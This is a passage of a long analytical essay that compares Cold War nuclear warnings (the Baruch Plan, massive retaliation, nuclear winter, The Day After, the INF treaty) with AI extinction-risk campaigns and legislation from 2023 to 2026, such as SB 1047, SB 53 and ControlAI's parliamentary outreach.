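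In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI blames the Baruch Plan's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That fits the Soviet objection to inspectors but leaves out the benefits the United States saw in its monopoly on the bomb. The United States was bringing its troops home from Europe and saw the bomb as a way to deter a Soviet invasion. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Baruch and his team preferred no deal to a weaker one because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Baruch had told the world it must choose between peace and destruction, but he and his colleagues saw continued American superiority as a tolerable third outcome.

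Naming only two outcomes doesn't limit officials' choices to those two, because officials will act on any outcome they think possible. The American scientists also reached only one of the two governments. They could publish and lecture widely at home, but Stalin, who decided Soviet policy, apparently didn't fear the bomb or an arms race very much.

The failure of the talks is therefore poor evidence against stark warnings. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were so many other obstacles that the talks would probably have failed even with clearer and better-informed policymaking. They also credit public alarm with part of what the campaign achieved. Late in 1945, domestic pressure pushed Truman to commit to the principle of international control before Byrnes had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. Within months, the United States, which had the only atomic bombs, was officially offering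 to give them up on certain conditions. Few governments would have considered such a plan in ordinary times, but Hiroshima and the world war had already frightened people before the scientists spoke out.

### Whether fear strengthened the case for superiority

Boyer argues that the main effect of the scientists' campaign was probably to increase support for building more atomic weapons. Americans learned from the scientists that the bomb was terrible, and after efforts at international control failed, most concluded that they would be safest with more and bigger bombs than anyone else. The public overwhelmingly supported Truman when he approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950.

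Eugene Rabinowitch, a campaigner who edited the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, came to a similar conclusion. In January 1951 he wrote that the campaign had left Americans "half-educated", because they understood the bomb's power but not that diplomacy offered the best escape from it. He thought the scientists had tried to frighten people into being rational but had driven many to "abject fear or blind hatred".

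The timing supports only part of this argument. In September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, even though about 90 percent thought the United States could not keep it for long. The wish to hold on to the advantage therefore came before most of the campaign.

Most of the American nuclear buildup came too late to be easily attributed to the scientists' campaign. Zaidi and Dafoe put the arsenal at around seven bombs at the end of 1946, when the campaign was at its height. It passed 100 in 1949 and 10,000 by 1959. By Boyer's own account, the scientists had lost most of their influence over the public by 1950. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949, and the Korean War began the next year. *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* describes these events as separate waves of anxiety, followed later by Soviet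 hydrogen bombs and the Sputnik satellite. Americans had good reasons to want a larger arsenal even without warnings from scientists such as Harold Urey.

Some people at the time expected fear to lead to concessions rather than a build-up. When several physicists warned in 1950 about what hydrogen bombs could do, critics quoted in Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* accused them of scaring the public into "forcing dangerous concessions to Russia". Nobody properly tested either prediction by comparing Americans who had heard the scientists with similar people who had not. Fear does not always end in a build-up, since the arms talks of the 1980s followed another wave of it.

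The evidence fits a narrower version of Boyer's argument. Fear of the bomb did not commit people to the scientists' remedy, and advocates of superiority could use the same fear once that remedy seemed out of reach. Rabinowitch's explanation also needs some correction, because the scientists had repeatedly told people about the remedy, but after December 1946 few could believe it was available. A campaigner who links extinction from AI to a treaty with China faces the same risk if the treaty talks collapse, because frightened listeners will look for something else that promises safety.

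### Massive retaliation and the problem of belief

By the early 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons, and each additional bomb added less strategic advantage. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in 1953, Oppenheimer wrote that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not, in any deep strategic sense, offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth. The Eisenhower administration nevertheless relied more heavily on nuclear weapons, partly because they cost less than large armies and partly because it wanted to avoid another long ground war like the one in Korea.

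Secretary of State John Foster Dulles explained the policy in a speech in New York on 12 January 1954. He said local defences would remain but needed the backing of "massive retaliatory power", which the United States would use "by means and at places of our choosing". Many listeners took him to mean that a Communist attack on a minor ally could lead to a nuclear attack on Moscow or Beijing. In Foreign Affairs that April, Dulles wrote that he did not intend to turn every local war into a world war, but people continued to call the policy "massive retaliation".

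Unlike the scientists, who had described a catastrophe in order to prevent it, Dulles was threatening to cause one, and the threat worked only if the other side believed he would carry it out. William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton, explained why the threat might fail in *The Requirements of Deterrence*, a paper he circulated in November 1954. A government that wants to deter an attack has to convince its opponent that it can carry out its threat, that the damage would outweigh anything the opponent could gain by attacking, and that it really would act. Massive retaliation easily met the first two conditions but was weak on the third.

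If the United States relied on the threat of total war and Communist troops seized a small territory in Asia, it could either start a nuclear war, in which Soviet bombers might destroy American cities, or back down. The attackers would know that the territory was not worth a nuclear war. They would also know that the United States had not used nuclear weapons in Korea, even when it was losing, and had let a besieged French garrison fall at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in May 1954. The threat was therefore less believable in small crises, which were the most likely kind, than in response to a Soviet attack on the United States itself. Kaufmann wanted the United States to have forces that could fight a limited war, so that it could make threats it might actually carry out.

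The economist Thomas Schelling found another answer, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". Instead of threatening certain war, a government can take a step that makes war more likely and that it cannot fully control. His example was two people in a rowing boat. If one says "row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, it might tip over whether he wants it to or not, so the other has a reason to start rowing.

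A threat to risk nuclear war is easier to believe than a threat to start one, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a government rates the loss of an ally at 10 and a nuclear war at 1,000. It would never choose war to save the ally, so a threat to do so is empty. But a step with a half-percent chance of leading to war has an expected loss of only 5, so the government might well take it. Its opponent faces the same small chance of disaster, which grows with every further step either side takes.

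General Maxwell Taylor, a former Army chief of staff, argued for a wider range of forces in *The Uncertain Trumpet*. The Kennedy administration adopted this approach, known as flexible response, after 1961, building up conventional forces and planning for responses between surrender and all-out war. During the Berlin crisis in July 1961, Kennedy told Americans that he wanted "a wider choice than humiliation or all-out nuclear action". NATO made flexible response its official strategy in 1967.

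Several European governments had resisted the change. They worried that if the United States could fight a limited war in Europe, the Soviet Union might think it could start one without risking its own cities. More options made the American threat easier to believe, but also made the first stages of a war look less terrible. Nobody can show which policy deterred better, because the Soviet Union did not attack Western Europe under either.

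### What carries over to AI

Kaufmann's argument applies most directly to the coalition that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, which would threaten force to stop anyone building superintelligence. A Chinese official might doubt that the United States would bomb a data centre and risk nuclear war because it suspected China of one forbidden training run, especially if the run looked only slightly over the limit. The sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe partly avoids this problem because it can start with a cyberattack and grow more severe.

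This lesson applies less closely to warnings. An official who hears that the AI race ends in dominance or extinction still has to make small decisions, such as whether to license one data centre or delay one model. She may accept that the race could end in disaster but doubt that any one of these decisions would cause it. Schelling's reasoning suggests describing a risk that grows with each step, so that she has a reason to refuse the next one. Dulles had threatened an enormous punishment for small offences. Soares's complaint about California's SB 1047 was the opposite, that its remedy was too small for an enormous danger.

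But people disbelieve threats and warnings for different reasons. Dulles would have had to help carry out his threat, so his audience asked whether he was willing to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares are warning about something they have no power to bring about, so people who doubt them question whether they are right. Adding other possible outcomes to their warning cannot make it correct, and the best answer to doubts about extinction is better evidence that it could happen.

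The atomic scientists could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so nobody in Congress doubted that the bomb worked. Officials who consider AI extinction have to judge an argument about systems that do not exist yet. But the scientists were also forecasting when they warned that the bomb could destroy the world, since seven bombs could not have done so in 1946. Seeing that the bomb could destroy a city also made generals want it.

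Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences. Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, but companies are building most of the advanced AI. Uranium plants seem easier to monitor than AI research, and accidents with a bomb are easier to understand and prevent. The military value of nuclear weapons also levels off once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, as Oppenheimer's remark implies, while nobody has identified a similar limit for AI.

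Groves's second option, supremacy, relied on the fact that an atomic bomb does nothing until someone uses it, so Americans could feel safe as long as only they had it. Superintelligence may act without anyone using it. Baruch's team saw supremacy as a fallback if talks failed in 1946, but officials who accepted the extinction doctrine would no longer see it that way. Officials who trusted their engineers to keep control of superintelligence would still see the same choice that Groves gave Congress.

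## Nuclear winter, The Day After and the arms talks of the 1980s

By 1983 the United States and the Soviet Union together had close to 50,000 nuclear weapons and were building more. That autumn a group of American scientists argued that a country could destroy itself by launching a large nuclear attack, even if its enemy never fired back, because smoke from the fires would freeze and starve people across the Northern Hemisphere. Four years later the two governments signed the first treaty to abolish a class of nuclear weapons. This sequence is the best historical evidence that warnings of total ruin can lead governments to hold back, although much else changed in those four years.

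### The claim that an attacker would die too

In the early 1980s a Swedish environmental journal asked the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen how a nuclear war would affect the atmosphere. Martin (1988) recounts in *Nuclear winter* that Crutzen and his colleague John Birks found that a war would harm the ozone layer less than people had feared, because newer warheads were smaller. But they calculated that smoke from the fires could block much of the sunlight.

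Five other scientists then worked out how cold it would get. The best known was Carl Sagan, an astronomer and television presenter. In Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement, Sagan (1983) explained that the group had first calculated how much large volcanic eruptions should cool the Earth, and that the results agreed well with actual measurements. For a nuclear war they expected the following sequence:

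1. Explosions set cities alight, and the fires give off thick black smoke. Explosions at ground level also throw up fine dust.
2. The hottest fires carry some of the soot very high, where rain is slow to wash it out.
3. The soot absorbs sunlight but lets heat from the ground escape into space, so the ground cools.
4. Winds spread the cloud around the Northern Hemisphere within a week or two, and later across the equator.
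5. Crops fail in the cold and dark, and many people who survived the explosions starve.

The main scenario in the paper by Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) was a war with 5,000 megatons of explosive power, less than half the total in the superpowers' strategic weapons. According to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), land temperatures in this scenario fell to about minus 20 degrees Celsius after a month. A scenario with only 100 megatons, all aimed at cities, also produced severe cooling.

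In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, published in Foreign Affairs, Sagan (1983) put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. A superpower would need at least 2,200 warheads, and perhaps as many as 4,500, to destroy the other side's missiles, bomber bases and command posts in a surprise attack. A first strike big enough to work would therefore probably be "tantamount to national suicide", even if the victim did not retaliate.

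Nuclear winter is the closest nuclear equivalent of "whoever wins, everyone dies". If it was real, it also avoided the weakness Kaufmann had found in massive retaliation, because the smoke would spread whatever the victim's leaders decided.

Sagan discussed ways that military planners might try to get around the warning. An attacker might use few enough warheads to stay below the threshold for nuclear winter, but Sagan thought this would leave too many of the enemy's weapons intact. Or a country might develop small, accurate warheads that burrow into the ground before exploding and so start few fires. He expected his findings to increase demand for such warheads, which he worried would make a first strike more tempting. He preferred to cut the world's strategic arsenals by more than 90 percent, which he believed would leave enough weapons to deter an attack but too few to cause a nuclear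 winter.

The scientists wanted to influence policy from the start. The American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022) describes their work as mainly for the public and explicitly intended to promote arms control. The Parade article appeared on 30 October 1983, the day before the findings were announced at a scientific conference in Washington. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports that the supplement reached more than 10 million Americans, with the question of whether nuclear war would be "the end of the world" on its cover. According to the historian William Knoblauch (2014), Sagan also worked with a public relations firm, toured colleges and helped produce television programmes.

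Sagan described the risk of extinction slightly differently to different audiences. In Foreign Affairs he quoted a group of 40 biologists, who had concluded that human extinction "cannot be excluded". In a short film, which Retro Report excerpts in a documentary about the episode, he called it "a real possibility".

### The revision of 1986

The 1983 paper used a one-dimensional model, which followed smoke up and down through the air but not sideways. Sagan acknowledged this and expected that a three-dimensional model would lower the estimated cooling by about 30 percent, but that the cooling would still be catastrophic. Many of the other scientists who went on to build models of the whole globe found much less cooling than he expected.

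Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had both worked on the theory from early on, summed up the new results in Foreign Affairs. *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986) predicted something closer to a "nuclear fall", which would still be ruinous. In a passage quoted by the writer Matt Ridley, Schneider gave the original apocalyptic conclusions "a vanishingly low level of probability". That December, Thompson told CBS that nothing in the simulations led him to think human extinction was "a real possibility", the same words Sagan had used in his film.

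The extinction claim had been weak from the beginning. Martin points out that the biologists mentioned human extinction only in the summary and conclusion of their paper, and never explained how everyone would die. He suggests that a modest population might well survive a failed harvest in Tasmania, a southern island with plentiful hydropower and many sheep. He also thinks readers easily misunderstood the 100-megaton scenario, which sounded like a hundred bombs on a hundred cities but involved a thousand bombs burning a vast number of cities of just the right size.

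Opponents used the revision to dismiss the whole theory. Seitz (1986) declared it dead in the Wall Street Journal. His article, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, opened with Sagan's own statement that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence than others do. The physicist Frank von Hippel, a former chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, told Retro Report that much of the public concluded the danger was exaggerated and that "they didn't have to worry about it".

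The public drew the wrong conclusion from the milder forecast, which still included failed harvests on top of the deaths from the explosions. Ridley writes that the theory has been effectively dead since 1986, but researchers revived it in 2007. The American Institute of Physics reports that recent models of a full-scale war show years of freezing summers and the deaths of perhaps half of humanity. Scientists still disagree about smaller wars. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory found that a war between India and Pakistan would have little effect on the climate, while a later study at Lawrence Livermore found a larger effect, though shorter than some earlier researchers had predicted.

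Loss of credibility was only one reason that interest in nuclear winter faded. Scouras and colleagues mainly blame the end of the Cold War, but also mention impractical policy proposals and the mixing of science with politics. Still, the episode shows a danger in basing a campaign on the threat of extinction. When better models ruled out the worst outcome, many people stopped worrying about famine as well. Soares and other campaigners who expect AI to kill everyone would face the same problem if new evidence pointed to a lesser disaster. Someone who had warned of several outcomes from the start would have less to retract.

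### Viewers before and after the film

Three weeks after Sagan's article in Parade, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States and its aftermath in Kansas. Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'*, puts the audience at about 100 million, and 62 percent of the households watching television at the time were tuned in. In the studio discussion that followed, Sagan told millions of viewers about nuclear winter.

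Many people expected *The Day After* to turn the public against the arms race. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) tested this in *Before and after the day after*, using random national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, some before it and some after. They called the results "unexpected". Most studies of this kind did not find that viewers became more hostile to nuclear weapons.

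Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, thought that reports of opinion polls gave the wrong impression of the film's effect. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and returned to the same people afterwards. As well as policy views, they looked at how prominent nuclear war was in people's minds and whether people believed their own political actions could help prevent it. These questions matter for a campaign because a film could leave someone's opinion of the arms race unchanged and still make them more likely to do something about it, or to think that nothing could be done.

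One study did find that students who watched the film felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards, while 316 students who had not seen it became more favourable towards nuclear warfare. The researchers suggested that publicity around the film had led non-viewers to think more about nuclear war, but in less negative terms than viewers did. However, the students had chosen whether to watch, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

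The film's effects may have been small partly because viewers already believed most of what it showed. A review of more than 50 studies going back to 1945 found that the typical American thought nuclear war somewhat unlikely, but imagined complete destruction and did not expect to survive. Powell argues in a University of Chicago master's thesis that nuclear war seemed no more imminent to the public after the film and Sagan's campaign than before, and suggests that people may have reached a saturation point. AI campaigners are in a different position because far fewer people have a settled idea of what superintelligence would do.

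### Reagan and the missile shield

President Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David about a month before the public did, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In a work also titled *The Day After*, Craig (2023) argues that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, caused a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy.

The rest of the diary entry makes this harder to accept. According to Mental Floss, Reagan wrote that the United States had to "do all we can to have a deterrent" and make sure there was never a nuclear war. He was already building up American nuclear forces for that stated purpose. The film upset him, but it does not seem to have changed his mind about what to do. Other events that autumn may also have affected him, including a NATO exercise in November that some Soviet officials reportedly feared was cover for a real attack.

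Reagan had also feared nuclear war for years. In a radio address in April 1982, 18 months before he saw the film, he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, used almost the same words in their joint statement at Geneva in November 1985. It mattered that both leaders now said this together, but Reagan cannot have got the idea from the film or from nuclear winter.

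Reagan did take up nuclear winter later, telling an interviewer in February 1985 that "a great many reputable scientists" expected no one to win a nuclear war, because it would "wipe out the Earth as we know it". He used the danger to justify the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles before they reached the United States, though an advocate of disarmament could have said the same thing about nuclear war. He had announced SDI in March 1983, before he saw *The Day After* and before Sagan published his findings, hoping to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His older fear of nuclear war helped produce the plan, and nuclear winter later gave him another argument for it.

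Sagan had tried to prevent this. Even optimistic experts expected 5 to 30 percent of attacking warheads to get through a missile defence. If the superpowers fired all of their strategic warheads, about 18,000, and only 5 percent got through, 900 would explode, which is within his range for a climatic catastrophe. He also expected a country facing such a defence to build more missiles to overwhelm it. These were good objections to relying on a shield in an all-out war, but someone terrified of missiles will still want something that might stop them. Similarly, an official who fears losing control of AI could put her hopes in better alignment research and see no need to slow down.

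Other officials fitted nuclear winter into policies they already supported. Congress ordered the Defense Department to study it, and the department's 1985 report concluded that the new findings "only strengthen the basic imperative" of preventing nuclear war. The department strongly disagreed with people who thought the prospect of climatic catastrophe would by itself deter the Soviet Union, and said the United States could not lower its standards for deterrence. Timothy Wirth, a Democratic congressman, drew the opposite lesson, that "we shouldn't build more, but we should build less."

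The historian Lawrence Badash concluded that the theory of nuclear winter was plausible but had little effect on policy. Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, credits the theory with influencing the American debate over nuclear weapons, though Knoblauch summarizes his article as finding that Congress largely ignored it. These judgments are compatible, because Congress held hearings and commissioned reports but did not adopt anything like the cuts Sagan wanted.

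### Gorbachev and the 1987 treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Reagan had proposed abolishing most of these missiles in November 1981, two years before the public heard of nuclear winter. The Soviet government refused then, so an explanation of the treaty has to include why the Soviet position changed.

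Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, said in a 2000 interview that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had shown that a nuclear war would be extremely destructive to all life on Earth, and that this knowledge was "a great stimulus" to act. Von Hippel also told Retro Report that Gorbachev had said the nuclear winter findings affected him.

Gorbachev was speaking long after the event, and he may have preferred to remember acting out of concern for humanity rather than because money was short. But he had good access to the science. Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* reported in 1983 that Soviet scientists had independently reached roughly the same conclusions as Sagan and his colleagues. One of those Soviet scientists, Evgeni Velikhov, later advised Gorbachev.

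Before Gorbachev, the Soviet government had used the theory mostly against the United States. It officially held that scientists had adequately proved nuclear winter, and it cited the theory to argue that even a limited nuclear war would be devastating. Leon Gouré, an American political scientist, told Congress in 1984 that there was no public sign that the theory had affected Soviet strategy or civil defence. Soviet citizens who raised the subject independently risked punishment. Vladimir Brodsky, a dissident who organised demonstrations about nuclear winter with an independent peace group, went to prison for "aggravated hooliganism".

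The same scientific warning thus had little visible effect on Soviet policy until a new leader took over. Gorbachev had other reasons to listen to it. The Soviet economy was in poor shape, and military spending made it worse. According to Knoblauch, Rubinson thinks nuclear winter may have given Gorbachev an additional reason to reduce military commitments, and lists it among many causes of the end of the Cold War. The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 also showed Soviet leaders how hard it was to deal with even one damaged reactor.

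Protest and personal contacts played a part too. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in Western Europe against new American missiles. In the United States, the campaign for a nuclear freeze, which called for both sides to stop adding weapons, had wide support. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues that pressure from the freeze movement helped bring the Reagan administration to the negotiating table. That pressure was strongest in 1982, so it could not have come from Sagan's findings or from *The Day After*. The movement also had a simple demand that supporters could put to their representatives.

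Matthew Evangelista, who studied the Soviet side, emphasises the scientists and doctors who met across the Cold War divide. Their influence matters most for Gorbachev's decision in February 1987 to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately, which made the treaty possible. At the Reykjavik summit four months earlier, he and Reagan had discussed eliminating all their nuclear weapons, but the talks collapsed because Gorbachev insisted on limits to SDI and Reagan refused. Evangelista credits Soviet scientists and their Western contacts with helping to persuade Gorbachev that the Soviet Union could cope with SDI without matching it. If he is right, these contacts helped by making SDI look less threatening, whereas Sagan's campaign had tried to make nuclear war look more threatening.

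The timing also makes it hard to credit the treaty directly to the extinction warning, because Thompson and Schneider had published their milder forecast 18 months before the signing. The treaty removed fewer than 3,000 missiles and left both countries far above Sagan's threshold, so either could still have caused the catastrophe he described. Fear of nuclear war, which Stalin had apparently not felt in 1946, probably helped by convincing both leaders that neither side could win one. But Gorbachev also needed to save money, and he had available a specific agreement that inspectors could check.

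### Information about nuclear winter in an experiment

*Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) tested whether learning about nuclear winter makes people less willing to use nuclear weapons. In January 2023, 11 months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Ingram surveyed 1,500 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States. Half of the respondents in each country first answered questions about nuclear winter and looked for one minute at two graphics based on a 2022 study that predicted mass starvation after a nuclear war. The others received no information.

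All the participants then read fictional news reports in which Russia responded to Ukrainian missile strikes by detonating three nuclear weapons over mostly rural parts of Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people. They rated five possible responses, from a nuclear strike on Russia to a ceasefire ultimatum.

| Group | Supported a nuclear strike without the information | Supported one with it |
|---|---|---|
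| All British participants | 21% | 18% |
| Conservative voters | 33% | 22% |
| All American participants | 21% | 17% |
| Democratic voters | 25% | 16% |

Across both countries, support fell from 21.0 to 17.7 percent. Ingram describes the results as statistically significant, but in a simple test of the overall counts, they are significant only when the two countries are combined. The effect is also small, about 0.08 standard deviations, which is less than a third of the average effect Tannenbaum and colleagues found for frightening messages.

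Ingram highlights the larger falls in backing for a nuclear strike among supporters of the two governing parties. The American figures imply that backing did not fall among participants who were not Democrats, since 62 of them backed a strike without the information and 65 with it. If this is more than chance, the graphics affected only Democrats, which would be a problem for anyone who needs votes from both parties.

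The graphics also showed deaths from the explosions themselves, and the informed group had just estimated how many people a nuclear war would kill, so some of the effect could come simply from thinking about nuclear war. Still, the direction of the effect supports Sagan's hope that people who understand the consequences will be slower to retaliate.

Few participants knew much about nuclear winter beforehand, but Sagan's campaign was better remembered than the later research. Nine percent of the Americans said they had a good understanding of the subject from the 1980s, compared with 5 percent who said they had one from recent academic studies.

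### Public willingness to use nuclear weapons

A very different experiment found much more support for a nuclear attack. For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), the political scientists Scott Sagan (not Carl Sagan) and Benjamin Valentino asked a representative sample of Americans in 2015 to imagine a war with Iran. Participants could continue a ground invasion that would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers, or attack an Iranian city and kill an estimated 100,000 civilians.

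As the researchers recall in a later exchange, *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a majority preferred the attack both in the version with a nuclear weapon (56 percent) and in the version with conventional bombs (67 percent). In another version the attack would kill 2 million Iranian civilians, and Scott Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that 60 percent of Americans would approve. Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty were more likely to support a nuclear attack.

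These results are a reason not to assume that people will reject a weapon because it is horrifying. In the scenario, all the civilian deaths were in Iran, and the attack would save American soldiers. Russia, unlike Iran, could retaliate against the United States and Britain with nuclear weapons. Carl Sagan warned that a nuclear attack would harm the attacker's own people even if the other side did not retaliate. The situation of an official who expects the United States to control superintelligence is closer to the Iranian scenario, because she imagines the worst consequences falling on someone else.

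The number of choices may also matter. Scott Sagan and Valentino made people choose between a costly invasion and a massacre. Ingram let people support or oppose each of five responses, and 84 percent of the British participants and 78 percent of the Americans supported sanctions, far more than supported a nuclear strike. The wars in the two studies were too different for a direct comparison, but some of the Americans who chose to bomb an Iranian city might have preferred a negotiated end to the war if the researchers had offered one.

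## What AI safety campaigns said and what followed, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, campaigners and AI researchers have warned governments in open letters, bills, private briefings and social media posts. Few of these warnings presented a choice between dominance and extinction. The best-known texts warned of extinction alone or of a longer list of dangers, and none said that the winner of a race would rule everyone else. The record is therefore much better evidence about the effect of extinction warnings than about the effect of the full "dominance or extinction" framing.

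A warning can also succeed in several ways. It can attract attention, worry officials, lead to a law, or slow AI development, and each of the first three can happen without the next.

### Three public statements

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, the single sentence that García Martínez shows to parliamentarians. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand in its *Statement on Superintelligence*.

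| Statement | Dangers it named | What it asked for | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Propaganda, lost jobs, machines that replace people, loss of control of civilisation | A pause of at least six months | 31,810 people |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Extinction | That the world treat the risk as a priority | AI scientists, company heads and other public figures |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, threats to national security, possible extinction | A ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | 134,015 people |

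The pause letter said the labs were in an "out-of-control race" and did not mention China. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop quickly. No leading lab stopped, and no government imposed one.

The framing may have had little to do with the absence of a pause in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a pause then "made little sense" because nobody could have used the time well. In his view, the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei ran one of the companies that would have had to pause, but his objection is reasonable, and describing the danger better would not have answered it.

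The extinction statement warned of a much starker danger but made no demands of anyone in particular. Its organisers wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who then ran the three leading labs, all signed it, though none had agreed to the pause. The word "extinction" evidently didn't put them off, probably because signing didn't commit them to anything. Later campaigners could quote the statement as an authority, but it called for so little that nobody can say whether it worked.

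The Statement on Superintelligence made the most drastic demand of the three and listed a fairly wide range of dangers, so a campaign can name several possible outcomes and still call for a drastic remedy. It attracted about four times as many signatures as the pause letter, but this is weak evidence that its wording helped, since anyone could sign either text online and far more people had used AI by 2025.

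### SB 1047 and the laws that passed

California's SB 1047, whose failure Soares blamed on its mildness, would have required more than annual safety reports. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to be able to switch off their models and to give their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held developers liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

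Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored California's AI safety bill SB 1047, told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that AI models could make it easier to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon, and that this was "not science fiction at all". He did not base his case on extinction. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Newsom accepted much of Wiener's case. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

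Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found Newsom's stated reasons for the veto hard to reconcile with the bill. The bill would mainly have required anyone who spent $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow safety protocols, and Newsom's message said that "safety protocols must be adopted". If those reasons were not the real ones, industry pressure is the obvious alternative explanation. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported opposition from across the technology sector, including from the prominent researcher Fei-Fei Li.

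The veto message gives Soares some support, because a governor who expected everyone to die probably would not have vetoed the bill for covering too few models. But Newsom had already conceded that a catastrophe was worth preventing, and he objected to how the bill tried to prevent it.

After the first bill, Newsom convened a panel of experts whose leaders included Li, one of that bill's best-known critics. The panel's report recommended more transparency and gave him something closer to the evidence he had asked for. In September 2025 he signed Wiener's follow-up bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It drops the shutdown requirement. The law counts an event as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, a threshold far below extinction.

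New York and Illinois followed. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to the trade publication The Paypers. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. In September 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that Newsom had signed two more bills, which set up outside assessments of new models and a register of AI auditors; neither bill contains a kill switch.

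A legislator could vote for any of these laws without believing in extinction or decisive advantage, because the risk of a large cyberattack would be reason enough. That probably made the laws easier to pass, but their modest demands probably did too. The two effects can't be separated, because the modest arguments always came with modest demands. All of the laws make development easier to monitor, but none requires a company to slow down, which is the outcome MIRI was worried about in 2024.

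### What ControlAI's supporters signed

ControlAI has the best record of getting legislators to sign a text that mentions extinction. Its *Campaign Statement*, which it asks British parliamentarians to sign, reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It says that specialised AI helps science and growth but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It also asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

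Signatories therefore endorse a text that reports others' warnings about extinction, without having to predict it themselves. The statement also doesn't ask for a ban. Even so, García Martínez recalls people telling ControlAI at the start that no lawmaker would support such strong wording. When the campaign began in December 2024, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, was apparently the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement about extinction from AI.

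*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, reports that ControlAI had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Among politicians who had a meeting and had not already supported the campaign, about half then signed. Roughly three full-time staff did the work. Both writers disclose a conflict of interest, as they belong to a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI.

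The count can't show that the word "extinction" persuaded the politicians, because they all heard much the same pitch and no comparison group heard about war or a coup instead. García Martínez thinks the messenger mattered a great deal, because she lacks the standing to convince a listener without the names of the scientists and company heads. The demand was also easy for members of the governing party to support, since ministers had already promised to do what it called for.

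Public support from parliamentarians has not yet changed the law. In December 2025, when ControlAI's campaign passed 100 supporters, the British government maintained that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. In March 2026 eleven MPs backed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but the Commons had not considered it by May. ControlAI recruited supporters quickly for its size. lgonza and the co-author compare its pace with that of older campaigns, including a Friends of the Earth campaign that won 412 MPs' signatures and a climate law in three and a half years. That campaign had at least 120 staff, and the public already accepted the problem.

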